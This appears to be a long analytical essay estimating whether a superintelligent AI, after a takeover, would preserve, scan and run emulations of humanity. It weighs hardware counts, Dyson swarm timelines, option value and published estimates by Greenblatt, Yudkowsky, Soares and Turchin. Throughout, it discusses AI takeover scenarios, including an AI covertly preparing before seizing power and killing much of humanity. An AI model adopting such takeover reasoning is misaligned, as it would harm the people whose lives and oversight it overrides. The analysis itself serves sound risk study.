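Al Bayan's *تجربة ناجحة لحفظ الدماغ من التلف بعد الوفاة* (2026) reported in June that an American company said it had preserved the brain's fine structure after death. Preserving that structure doesn't prove that the person's memories are still there. Neuroscientists in one survey gave a median estimate of 40% for the chance that a well-preserved brain retains its long-term memories.

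All 8.3 billion brains would weigh about 12 million tonnes and fill a cube about 215 metres on each side. They would weigh far less than the hard drives, and about a fifth as much as a single copy of everyone's compressed images stored at a million atoms per bit. In permanent shade far from the Sun, the brains would stay cold without refrigeration.

Preserved tissue also keeps information that a scan might miss. If the AI scanned everyone and later found that emulations needed a protein it had not labelled, scanning would already have destroyed the original brains. If it preserved the brains first, it could experiment on a few before choosing a method for the rest.

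But the AI can't back up preserved tissue. One accidental thaw could destroy the only record of a person, and checking the tissue closely would mean cutting into it. The AI would also have to work quickly if it wanted to include everyone alive at the takeover. To preserve them all within a year, it would have to process about 23 million people a day.

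## Scarcity in the first years after a takeover

Preserving 23 million people a day would be a job for the AI's first year, when it would have only the factories, power stations and chips that people had already built. On those chips it could run about 2,000 emulations. Running everyone takes less than a billionth of the Sun's output, but it also takes about four million times as many chips as there are on Earth. (The calculations in this section are new unless the text names a source.)

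### The chips that exist now

The research group Epoch AI keeps a running count of the world's AI chips. One of its analyses, *Largest AI Data Center*, puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock had tripled during that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so about 13.5 million of them were new. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept to that trend in 2026, the stock at the end of the year would be:

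20.2 million + 2.5 × 13.5 million ≈ 54 million H100-equivalents

At 20,000 chips per person, that is enough for the AI to run 2,700 people. The lower figure of 2,000 people assumes 40 million chips, a total based on AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*.

The count probably overstates the computing power the AI would have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* includes chips that nobody has installed yet and doesn't subtract the ones that have worn out. It also rates each chip by its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is a poor guide to how well the chip would run a brain. Most of the estimates have an uncertainty range spanning about a factor of two. Data centres also draw roughly twice the rated power of their chips, so on Earth one emulated person would take about 28 million watts instead of 14 million.

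The chips for one person also need to be close together. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large sites, some of them unfinished in July 2026, add up to about 12 million H100-equivalents. Those sites could run 600 emulated people.

The AI would also need chips for itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers were using a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most, with 1.7 million. That year it used roughly half of its computing to serve around a billion users and the rest for research and training. The same hardware could run 87 emulated people.

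Nobody knows how much hardware a superintelligence would use. If one copy of a leading model takes 8 to 16 H100s, the chips needed to emulate one person could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies, which could design better chips, manage factories or watch for resistance. Even if each copy of the superintelligence took a thousand H100s, emulating one person would mean giving up 20 copies. Computing power was already short before any takeover. Sevilla estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

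### Twenty-two doublings

Going from 2,000 people to 8.3 billion takes a 4.15-million-fold increase in hardware, which is almost exactly 22 doublings. How long that takes depends on the doubling time:

| Time to double | Time until everyone could run | Date, if growth starts at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 44 years | 2070 |
| 1 year | 22 years | 2048 |
| 7 months | 12 years 10 months | 2039 |
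| 3 months | 5 years 6 months | 2032 |
| 1 month | 1 year 10 months | 2028 |

Because growth is exponential, errors in the starting figure hardly matter. If the AI had half as many chips as Epoch AI estimates, it would need one more doubling.

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But AI chips are still a small part of the world economy and have grown by taking a larger share of it. They could not keep growing this fast for 13 years unless mines, power stations and chip factories eventually grew as fast too.

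Heat and power would also limit how many emulations could run on Earth. After about nine doublings, the emulations would use as much power as humanity does now. After about fifteen, they would give off heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, enough to warm it by a little under 1 °C. Running everyone on the ground with nuclear power would warm the planet by nearly 50 °C, even before counting the data centres' overheads. Solar panels would avoid the extra heat, but panels with 20% efficiency covering the whole planet would supply less than a third of the power needed. With chips like the H100, the last few doublings would have to happen in space.

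Better technology could replace some of this growth. If new designs gave the AI a thousand times as much speed and memory for the same power and factory output, it would need only 12 more doublings. If it instead used distilled copies that each fit on one chip, it could start by running 40 million of them and run everyone after eight doublings, though such copies might not preserve much of the person.

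After that, the pace depends on how quickly machines can build more machines, and published estimates differ enormously. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe a self-replicating space probe, designed by Robert Freitas in 1980, that would have taken 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel slowly. They also cite the acorn, which weighs about a gram and runs on sunlight, yet builds a large structure that makes more acorns. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature can do, which would make 500 years far too pessimistic. But we can't infer from this whether a superintelligence's factories would double in a year or a week.

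### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg also worked out a timetable for building a Dyson swarm from Mercury. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight on the panels becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power launches rock into space. Lifting one kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules. Half of the rock is suitable for collectors, and turning it into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years. The new collectors beam their power back to Mercury to lift more rock.

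For the first square kilometre:

sunlight: 9 × 10^9 watts
power for lifting: 9 × 10^9 ÷ 3 ÷ 10 = 3 × 10^8 watts
rock lifted: 3 × 10^8 ÷ (9 × 10^6) ≈ 33 kilograms a second
new collectors, at 3.92 kilograms per square metre: about 4.3 square metres a second, or 670 square kilometres in five years

The first panels multiply several hundredfold within one cycle. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

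The timetable leaves out the time needed to invent the machines and get the first ones to Mercury. It also assumes that every step runs without people, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the planet's hot core could be a problem. But their numbers are cautious, and the five years they allow for processing a piece of rock is a long time. With a six-month cycle, the job would take about five or six years. That is more than a tenth of the original time, because each collector would have less time to gather the energy needed to make new ones.

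On the original timetable, the collectors would supply enough power to run everyone on H100s after perhaps 15 to 20 years, but the emulations would use all of it. The supply would then grow about tenfold every two or three years, so the emulations would need only 1% of it about five years later, and about a billionth by the time the swarm was complete. An AI that intended to run people would therefore give up a much smaller share of its power by starting a decade later. Scarcity can explain why the archive stays off in the early years, but not why it would still be off a thousand years later.

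### Why delay may be the largest cost

While the AI is growing, using machines for people also means giving up the growth those machines would have produced. If its chips double every seven months and it sets aside a tenth of them for emulations, it needs about a month to get back to where it was. Setting aside 1% delays it by about three days.

The Sun's output in one month could run emulations of everyone alive on H100s for about 260 million years. If scanning people delayed an AI's Dyson swarm by a month, the AI would lose far more energy than it would use to run them for as long as recorded history.

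Delay also puts distant galaxies out of reach, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched now at 99% of the speed of light could eventually reach about 4.13 billion galaxies, the farthest of them about 13.3 billion light years away. Waiting a year brings that limit closer by roughly one light year, so the AI loses a thin outer shell of the volume it could have reached:

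3 × 1 ÷ 13.3 billion × 4.13 billion ≈ 0.9 galaxies a year

As a share of everything within reach, that is about 2 parts in 10 billion.

Greenblatt's estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* are consistent with this. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that it would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI will eventually control. Leaving the Earth intact would cause a longer delay, though he has said in discussion that it would probably be less than a year and almost certainly less than three. Keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or less.

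A trillionth corresponds to a delay of about a day and a half, which seems too short for scanning everyone. Greenblatt has noted that uploading causes delay too, because the AI has to gather people and scan them before they die. He thought this would take about as long as moving them into shelters, so uploading might use as little as a thousandth of the resources needed to keep people alive, or might use no fewer. Once everyone has been gathered, their upkeep hardly matters to a patient AI. By his estimate, even giving humanity a whole star after a few decades would use far less than 10^-20 of the available resources.

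Saving people can take much longer than the delay it causes. In Greenblatt's version, the AI expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters, then slows down only as much as it must to keep people alive while they move in. The same approach could work for preserving brains but works badly for scanning, because scanning everyone with known methods would take more energy than humanity now uses in 6,000 years. A delay of a day and a half is believable only if the AI preserves people first and scans them later, when it has far more resources.

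One commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that even a billionth of the reachable galaxies is a huge amount in absolute terms. A billionth is about four galaxies by Armstrong and Sandberg's count, and a trillionth is around 400 million stars if the reachable galaxies are like the Milky Way. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give up that share of resources, however large in absolute terms. His definition doesn't settle whether an AI would care in that way.

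### Impatient and competing AIs

Greenblatt's small numbers depend on the AI being patient. He says that slight caring might not be enough if a month's delay would lose the AI much more than a millionth of what it values. An AI that valued each year 1% less than the year before, which many people would call patient, would lose about 0.08% from a month's delay, roughly 800 times his threshold.

Impatience also removes some reasons for making an archive at all. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a payment from aliens that arrives in 10,000 years is worth about 10^-44 as much as the same payment today. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience make takeover less likely. An impatient AI would gain less from ruling the distant future and would be more willing to accept a deal with people now.

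Competition could make even a short delay harmful to an AI. Suppose several AIs share power after the takeover and each doubles its industry every seven months. If one stops expanding for a month to move people into shelters, its industry ends up about 9% smaller than it would have been, or 50% smaller if industry doubles every month. That AI might lose everything if they were all racing for the same planets, though the delay might not matter if they trusted one another to keep to an agreed division of space.

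A kind AI would also have to restrain other AIs. Greenblatt expects that if even some AIs want to expand quickly, they will, unless the rest coordinate with them or fight them. One AI's restraint wouldn't save anyone, because a rival could still boil the oceans. Brains in cold storage might be easier to protect than a living planet, since the AI could move them somewhere nobody else wanted.

### What an AI could do while it waits

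Turchin argues that an AI should become less inclined to kill people as it grows. The gain from killing them is very high during the takeover, when they could still fight back, and high while the AI is building a Dyson swarm and wants the Earth's atoms. Once the swarm is complete, he puts the gain at about 10^-12, the value of closing the hole in the swarm that lets sunlight reach the Earth. For an AI that controls a galaxy, he puts it at about 10^-35.

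These figures are best read as illustrations. Based on the Earth's share of the Sun's light, the hole would lose several hundred times more energy than Turchin says, and that light is about 7 × 10^-21 of the Milky Way's total output. Both corrected figures are still tiny, so his point about the trend holds.

Turchin adds that a young AI lacks the resources to scan everyone, so if it wants brain records, it may have to keep people alive until it can scan them. By then it will hardly need their atoms. He wants young AIs to avoid doing anything irreversible before they understand why people might be useful later.

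The AI has to spare people during the two stages when it gains the most from killing them. Turchin suggests a compromise, a space station with an apartment for each person. It would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, which is about 120 cubic metres per person and a billionth of the Earth's volume.

Someone who debated this with Turchin answered that cold storage would be enough, and that freezing brains or filling them with resin should take far fewer resources than building apartments in space. The numbers support this. All human brains together would fill about 1/100,000 of the volume of Turchin's station. Cooling them to −130 °C means removing about 5 × 10^15 joules of heat. Even if the refrigerators needed ten times that much energy, they would use less than humanity does in an hour.

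Reaching everyone is harder. If one robotic station could preserve ten people a day, the AI would need 2.3 million stations to finish within a year, along with the chemicals and transport. That is a large industry, but far smaller than one with the trillions of microscopes needed to scan everyone. So Turchin's argument protects living people only if the AI has some reason to prefer them alive. If it wants only the information in their brains, it can freeze them early and take the Earth apart.

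An AI that wasn't ready to preserve brains when it took over would still lose many people. Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill around 25% of people on average, assuming that industrial expansion doesn't wipe everyone out. An AI that wanted a complete archive would therefore have to build the stations before it seized power, while it was presumably still trying not to attract attention.

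The main choices differ in what the AI has to give up early and in what it can still do afterwards:

| Choice | Early cost | What remains possible | What the AI can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people on Earth | Probably under a year of delay | Everything below | Deaths that happen in the meantime |
| Move people into shelters | Probably under a month of delay | Preserving, scanning and running them | Damage to the Earth |
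| Preserve their brains | A large industry, but little energy | Scanning and running them | The end of their biological lives |
| Scan and store them | More energy than humanity uses in 6,000 years | Running them | The loss of the brain and anything the scan missed |
| Do nothing | None | Almost nothing | The loss of nearly everyone |

The AI can move down the first four rows but not back up. Switching on an emulation, however, is reversible, because the AI can save a copy first and pause the person at any time. It therefore loses very little by delaying the decision to run people, as long as the records survive.

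Leaving people alive keeps the most choices open, but it doesn't preserve everyone. About 60 million people die each year, so nearly 2 billion would die during the 31 years it takes to dismantle Mercury. The AI would lose them unless it preserved each one at death. It could freeze people as they die and leave the rest alone until the swarm is finished. It wouldn't have to decide whether to scan anyone until then, when it would have plenty of power to do it.

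## Whether a negligible cost makes it likely that people are run

An AI that waited until its swarm was complete could run everyone alive on less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Whether it would bother depends on a comparison:

run one more person for one more hour if: benefit > opportunity cost

Both depend on the AI's own goals, and the opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same hardware and power. If the benefit is zero, no cost above zero is low enough. The AI would leave the person off even if running them took a single watt, because it could put the watt towards something it wanted. (The calculations in this section are new unless the text names a source.)

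Wealth makes the AI more likely to run people only if it has already done most of what it wants, so that the best remaining use of its computing power is worth little to it.

### Forty-one stones

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to their book, that people do very few of the things they could easily do. Keeping forty-one stones in your house would take almost no money or effort, but you almost certainly don't do it, though reading this may give some people a reason to, such as spite. Likewise, most people never give the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar that would keep it well fed.

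Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI would not spare even the 800 gigawatts that 8 billion living bodies need unless it cared about the result "more than every other thing it could achieve with 800 gigawatts".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), made the same argument with money. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is like $77 out of the $170 billion that the businessman Bernard Arnault was worth. Arnault could spend $77 on almost anything, but whether he does depends far more on what he wants than on how much he has. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before he had paid for three billion things, and there are far more possible things to spend it on. On the same scale, running everyone on H100s would correspond to about $52, and keeping 8 billion bodies alive to less than a twentieth of a cent.

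The AI could have reason to run humanity even if it valued some other uses of the power more. The Sun's output divides into about 3.3 billion blocks of power, each large enough to run everyone on H100s. If the AI's projects were all different and none was worth doing twice, running humanity would only have to be among the best 3.3 billion uses of a block. But if the AI had a favourite project that was just as valuable the billionth time, running humanity would have to be worth more than that project.

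### The exchange about paused uploads

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or was racing against rivals:

0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

He also includes the possibility that the AI never gets round to it. People and organisations are bad at pursuing tiny aims unrelated to the rest of their work, though he thinks an AI running a vast industry might do better.

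Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a similar view in a comment under Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by a billionth to a trillionth, and that the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover was closer to 50% than 99%.

These are estimates of whether people survive, not of whether an archive runs. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* wrote that an AI could keep people as paused uploads and wake them only if it found a reason to, such as meeting another AI that valued biological minds. The commenter thought such a meeting so unlikely that being paused would be effectively the same as being dead.

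Greenblatt agreed that an upload that never wakes counts as dead. But he said that running some uploads would take such a tiny share of cosmic resources that he would expect it to happen if there was "literally any motive to run them".

This answers only part of the objection. An AI could run some of the uploads and never run billions of others. Greenblatt also assumes the AI has a motive to run people, but it might have made the archive for another reason. If it wanted something to sell, the records alone might be enough. If it slightly wanted those particular people to go on living, it would have a reason to run them from the start, but that slight desire would still have to compete with everything else it wanted.

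### A fixed share or the best use

Imagine two AIs that each have a main project and also care about people. Both give people a weight, w, of one billionth. If x is the power that goes to the project and y is the power that goes to people, their goals could be:

fractional AI: value = ln(x) + w × ln(y)
best-use AI: value = x + w × y

Because of the logarithms, the fractional AI gains less from each extra watt it spends on the same aim. It does best when moving a watt from one aim to the other would gain nothing, which happens when 1/x = w/y, or y = w × x. It therefore gives people a billionth as much power as the project, however much power it has in total.

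The best-use AI gets the same value from every watt it spends on the project. If it moved one watt from the project to running people, it would lose one unit of value and gain a billionth of a unit, so it spends no power on them.

| Power available | Fractional AI | Best-use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 54 million H100s | Nobody, since people get a twentieth of one chip | Nobody |
| The Sun | Everyone, three times over | Nobody |
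| The Milky Way | Everyone, 200 billion times over | Nobody |

For the best-use AI, a small change in the weight can determine whether anyone is run. If w rose from just below one to just above it, the AI would switch from running nobody to running everyone it cared about before doing anything else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people will probably survive with a tiny share of the universe. One commenter called this outcome a fragile balance, because people would die out if they were worth slightly less to the AI and would share power if they were worth slightly more.

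The commenter who told Greenblatt that a billionth of the reachable galaxies is still a huge amount thinks the best-use AI is the normal case. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Even a person who likes some variety might buy only their five favourite fruits.

Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight preference, not what he means by slight caring. He accepted that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not keep people, but humans often care about more than that. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter answered that caring in proportion to wealth makes sense for humans but fits badly with AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful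 behaviour.

Neither of them has evidence from a superintelligence, and an AI could have goals of both kinds. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay imagines an AI whose goals have a hundred parts. Most might be easy to satisfy, but probably at least one could always be satisfied slightly better with a little more energy, and that alone would give the AI a reason to take all the Sun's light.

An AI with a goal it could never fully satisfy might still run people. Once it had satisfied its easy goals, running people would only have to be worth more to it than spending the same energy on the remaining goal, which might be a weak one. Suppose the AI valued spending the Sun's whole output on that goal at one point, and a smaller share at proportionally less. Running everyone on H100s takes 3 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, so a benefit of a billionth of a point would be enough.

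A slight preference could also fail over time. The peaches commenter points out that an AI following a long plan has many chances to change its mind and do something it likes better. If an AI had a 99% chance each year of deciding to keep people running, and never restarted them once it stopped, the chance that they were still running would be 37% after a century and about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand years. An AI that could bind itself to a decision would avoid this.

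### Competing aims

Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI might care about people but care as much or more about an almost endless list of other things. How much this matters depends on which kind of AI it is. Suppose a fractional AI set aside 1% of its power for minor aims and divided it equally:

| Number of minor aims | Share for people | Around the Sun | With the Milky Way |
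|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10^-9 | Everyone | Everyone |
| 1 trillion | 10^-14 | 270,000 people | Everyone |

So a long list of minor aims might only delay a fractional AI in running people, but for a best-use AI, each extra aim might be worth more to it than running people.

That commenter thought the chance that an AI would spare people out of niceness should be at most about 25%, and personally thought it was much lower. They put the chance that trade would save people from something like death at no more than 50%, and said they would go below 1% if they didn't doubt their own reasoning.

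Greenblatt later estimated a probability of about 35% that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, and about 75% that trade would give them a reason to. The second estimate is conditional on the AIs caring about acausal trade and on nobody offering more for a different outcome. A ten-billionth of the output of four Suns would be enough to run everyone on H100s.

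A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader also gave an example in which an AI loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 10 points if it lets people use a star, and gains 1,000 points if it uses the star itself. Killing 8 billion people would lose it far more points than it could gain from a star, so it spares them, but it gives them only what they need to stay alive.

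With the same numbers, an AI that doesn't count a stored person as killed would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing everyone, but it would never run the people in its archive. Storing them already avoids the whole loss of 8 billion points, and running them would only use power that the AI would rather spend on something else.

### Distorted aims and imitations

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with a small preference for preserving people would probably want to change them too. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they point out that even people who want to preserve nature might change parts of it if they could, for instance by giving an anaesthetic to animals that insect larvae eat alive.

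They also list ways in which an AI could care a little and still get it badly wrong. It might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or count all life forms nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. In another example, the AI digitises everyone's brain, puts them in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master the environment become permanent dictators until the stars die out. This AI does run everyone, so a distorted preference could result in bad lives as well as in nobody being run.

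Soares, who posts as So8res, made a similar argument in reply to Greenblatt. He thinks existing people probably wouldn't be the best possible version of whatever the AI liked about humans, and that the result would be bad even if they were.

Greenblatt thinks that respecting what existing beings want is a fairly natural aim. If humans met aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet, he doubts that we would do anything to them as bad as killing them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly suggests that training on human writing might leave an AI about as willing to save us as people would be to save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if doing so was safe and took almost no resources. One critic objected that Greenblatt was generalising from a single example, since humans are the only minds anyone has seen develop such an aim.

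A substitute that takes fewer resources might also satisfy the preference. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this with giving a plush toy to someone who wants a pet. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares writes that horses are still around because some people enjoy having them, but that an AI would keep people around only if it enjoyed them more than any puppets it could build from the same atoms.

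A best-use AI could prefer imitations to emulations even if the imitations were poor substitutes. An imitation that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 1/600 of the arithmetic that an emulation takes in the central case. If each imitation gave the AI only 1% as much satisfaction as an emulation, 600 of them would together give six times as much for the same amount of arithmetic. But no number of imitations would satisfy an AI that wanted particular people to live.

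### What else running people could give the AI

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a mature superintelligence would have no practical use for humanity. The essay presents this as good news, because such an AI would have no reason to exploit people as farmers exploit animals. But it would also have no reason to run them unless it cared about them or received something in exchange.

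Work is the easiest benefit to rule out. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate. The economic principle of comparative advantage doesn't rule out the same outcome for people. It shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2024 essay, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trade cuts the labour this takes from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing.

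The AI decides whether an emulated worker exists. Running one on H100s would take 20,000 chips, which could instead run more than a thousand copies of a current AI model. To be worth running for their work, the emulated person would have to produce more than the AI could with the same chips, and it seems very unlikely that any human would.

Knowledge is a more plausible benefit. An AI might want to study how an evolved species thinks, perhaps to prepare for meeting another one. But the value of each extra person falls quickly. If the AI ran a random sample of people to find out how many would make a certain choice, the margin of error would shrink with the square root of the sample size:

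| People in the sample | Margin of error, in percentage points | Power on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 14 billion watts |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 14 trillion watts |
| 8.3 billion | 0.001 | 1.2 × 10^17 watts |

Running everyone instead of a million people takes 8,300 times as much power and changes the answer only in the second decimal place or so. Rare kinds of people might need a special search, but the AI could perhaps find them from their brain records without running everyone.

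The AI could also save its results. A program that starts from the same brain record, with the same inputs and the same random numbers, produces the same life every time, so the AI would learn nothing new from a second run. A record of what someone did in 80 years, at about 10 bits a second, would take only about 3 gigabytes. If the AI later had a question about that life, it could look up the answer.

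Answering new questions might still require new runs. *AI Needs Us?* argues that people and their societies are probably so complex that even a superintelligence could predict them only with a simulation on the scale of reality itself. The essay quotes Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which models of people accurate enough to make such predictions hope and suffer as people do, so switching them off amounts to genocide.

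This may be right about exact predictions. Nobody has shown a shortcut for predicting every word a person would say over ten years. But small errors compound, so even a full emulation gives one plausible life and not a certain forecast. After a takeover, the AI would have little use for more precision than that, because humans would no longer control anything. It could estimate how most of them would react to a situation from saved runs, or from a much smaller model trained on those runs. The moral argument in the novel doesn't clearly favour running people either, because an AI that considered it murder to stop an emulation might decide never to start one.

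### Running a few people or running everyone

Almost every motive for running people needs only some of them:

| What the AI wants | How many people it has to run |
|---|---|
| To check that the archive works | A few thousand, briefly |
| To learn how humans behave | Thousands to millions, until new runs teach it little |
| To have some humans in existence | A village or a city |
| To avoid having killed anyone | Possibly nobody |
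| To let the people in the archive go on living | Everyone, for as long as possible |

An AI could check the archive by running only a small sample of the people in it. If it tested 3,000 randomly chosen records and they all worked, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one record in a thousand was faulty. Running 3,000 people at once would take 42 gigawatts on H100s, about a twentieth of the power that humanity's living bodies use. An AI could easily do this even if it cared nothing for them, and might finish within a day. But each person in the archive would have only about a 1 in 2.8 million chance of being tested.

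Greenblatt's prediction that some uploads would run could therefore be right even if almost everyone were never run. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI had a 60% chance of running only a test of 3,000 people, a 10% chance of running everyone, and a 30% chance of running nobody. Someone in the archive would then have about a 10.00002% chance of waking up. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the AI wants those particular people to live.

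## The value of keeping records without running them

An AI that had no wish for the people in its archive to live might still refuse to delete them. It could always run them later if it found a reason to, but it could never undo a deletion. Economists call the worth of keeping such a choice open *option value*. It can justify storing an archive even if the AI expects never to use it. (The calculations in this section are new unless the text names a source.)

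### Irreversible decisions

The idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that when nobody yet knows how much permanent damage to nature will matter, an efficient policy will generally put some restriction on the activities that cause it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

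Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the argument with a piece of wild land that its owner can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much the land is worth in each state. The option value is what the owner gains by leaving the second decision until then:

option value = average value of the best choice made after learning − value of the best choice made before learning

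The value of being able to learn more before deciding can't be negative, because an owner can ignore useless information. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, used the average future value, as if nobody would learn anything in the meantime.

According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, the argument requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn by waiting, but it holds even if the decision-maker doesn't dislike risk.

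Investors face a similar problem. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, describes a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the firm's two plans are worth:

build now: 1,100 − 800 = $300
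wait a year, then build only if the price rises: 0.5 × (1,650 − 800) ÷ 1.1 ≈ $386

Building now would be profitable, but waiting is worth $86 more because the firm can avoid building the factory if widgets will sell for only $50. Pindyck says that a firm "kills" its option when it invests, so it should count the lost option as part of the cost. If the factory cost less than $642, though, building now would be better, because the year of lost sales would matter more than knowing the price.

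Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed this theory in a 1994 book. Fisher argues that their option value is formally the same as the one for wild land, although the OECD chapter cites later work that treats the two as distinct but related.

### A two-period example

Deleting the records is permanent, while keeping them lets the AI run them later. Suppose the AI has already scanned everyone. Storing the records for one more period takes 1 unit of energy, and running everyone takes 100. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that next period the AI will find a use for running them worth 10,100 units, or 10,000 after subtracting the energy to run them. The expected benefit of storing the records for that period is therefore 10 units, compared with the 1 unit that storage takes.

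| Plan | If a use turns up | If no use turns up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the records, and run everyone next period regardless | 9,999 | −101 | −90.9 |
| Keep the records, and run everyone only if a use turns up | 9,999 | −1 | 9 |

The AI should keep the archive, even though there is a 99.9% chance that it will use resources on storage and get nothing back. If a thousand AIs in separate galaxies all did this, about 999 would lose one unit each and one would gain 9,999.

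The option value of keeping the records is 10 units, and storage uses up one of them. All of this value comes from what the AI might learn before deciding whether to run everyone next period. If it had to decide now, it would decide against running them and would have no reason to keep the records.

More generally, the archive is worth keeping for another period if:

chance of a use × net gain from the use > cost of storage

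In the example, any chance above 1 in 10,000 is enough. Keeping the real archive on ordinary hard drives takes about 1/100,000 of the power needed to run everyone on H100s. If using the records once would bring a net gain equal to the energy needed to run everyone for a year, a 1 in 100,000 chance of using them each year would justify the hard drives. Denser storage would make that threshold much lower.

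The hard part is estimating the chance and the gain. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. An AI might likewise find that its estimate of what people could be worth to it mattered far more than any adjustment for the value of waiting.

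In an open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) uses option value to argue for sparing humanity. An AI that plans to turn planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, some of which might give it a reason to want people. It might discover a universal morality that values biological life, or meet another evolved species and want data on how such creatures behave. Chakrabarti grants that an AI could destroy the biosphere and recreate it later, but thinks this might take more resources than leaving it alone. The recreated humans would also be less inclined to trust the AI.

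Most of the argument from option value supports keeping an archive about as well as it supports keeping people alive. Brain records would preserve the data on an evolved species, and an AI that later came to value human lives could start running the records then. So option value is a weak reason to keep people alive in the meantime.

Chakrabarti also asks that any AI determined to destroy the biosphere first make sure it can restore what it destroys. The same advice applies to an archive, because the option to run the records later is worthless if the AI can't use it. This gives the AI a reason to test a few thousand records, but not to run everyone.

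### Running a copy leaves the record intact

The AI can run a person without losing the record, whereas an owner who clears a forest no longer has the forest. It can copy the record, run the copy and keep the original unchanged. If it ran a copy of one woman for an afternoon and then stopped, it would lose only the computing used that afternoon.

Option value therefore explains why an AI would keep the archive, but not why it would leave the emulations off. Waiting saves little energy, because a swarm that runs on sunlight can't store most of the energy it collects. Power that doesn't go to running people in a given hour goes to something else, so the AI only has to decide whether that other use is worth more.

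Preserved brains are an exception. Known scanning methods destroy the tissue, so an AI that scanned a frozen brain today could not rescan it later with a better scanner. The AI therefore has the same reason to wait as Pindyck's firm.

Waiting also makes sense for an AI that would refuse to switch anyone off once they were running. For that AI, starting someone is a permanent commitment. Suppose that running one person for good takes 100 units, and that the AI will soon learn whether this is worth 220 units to it or nothing, with equal chances. Ignoring whatever it loses during the short wait:

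start now: 0.5 × 220 − 100 = 10
wait, then start only if it is worthwhile: 0.5 × (220 − 100) = 60

This AI would wait because it thinks it would be wrong to pause people once they are running, even though starting now is better than never starting. An AI willing to pause people could start at once and stop if it learned that running them was worth nothing.

### Other reasons to leave the archive off

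The simplest reason is still that running people would do nothing for the AI's goals. Other explanations need more particular assumptions.

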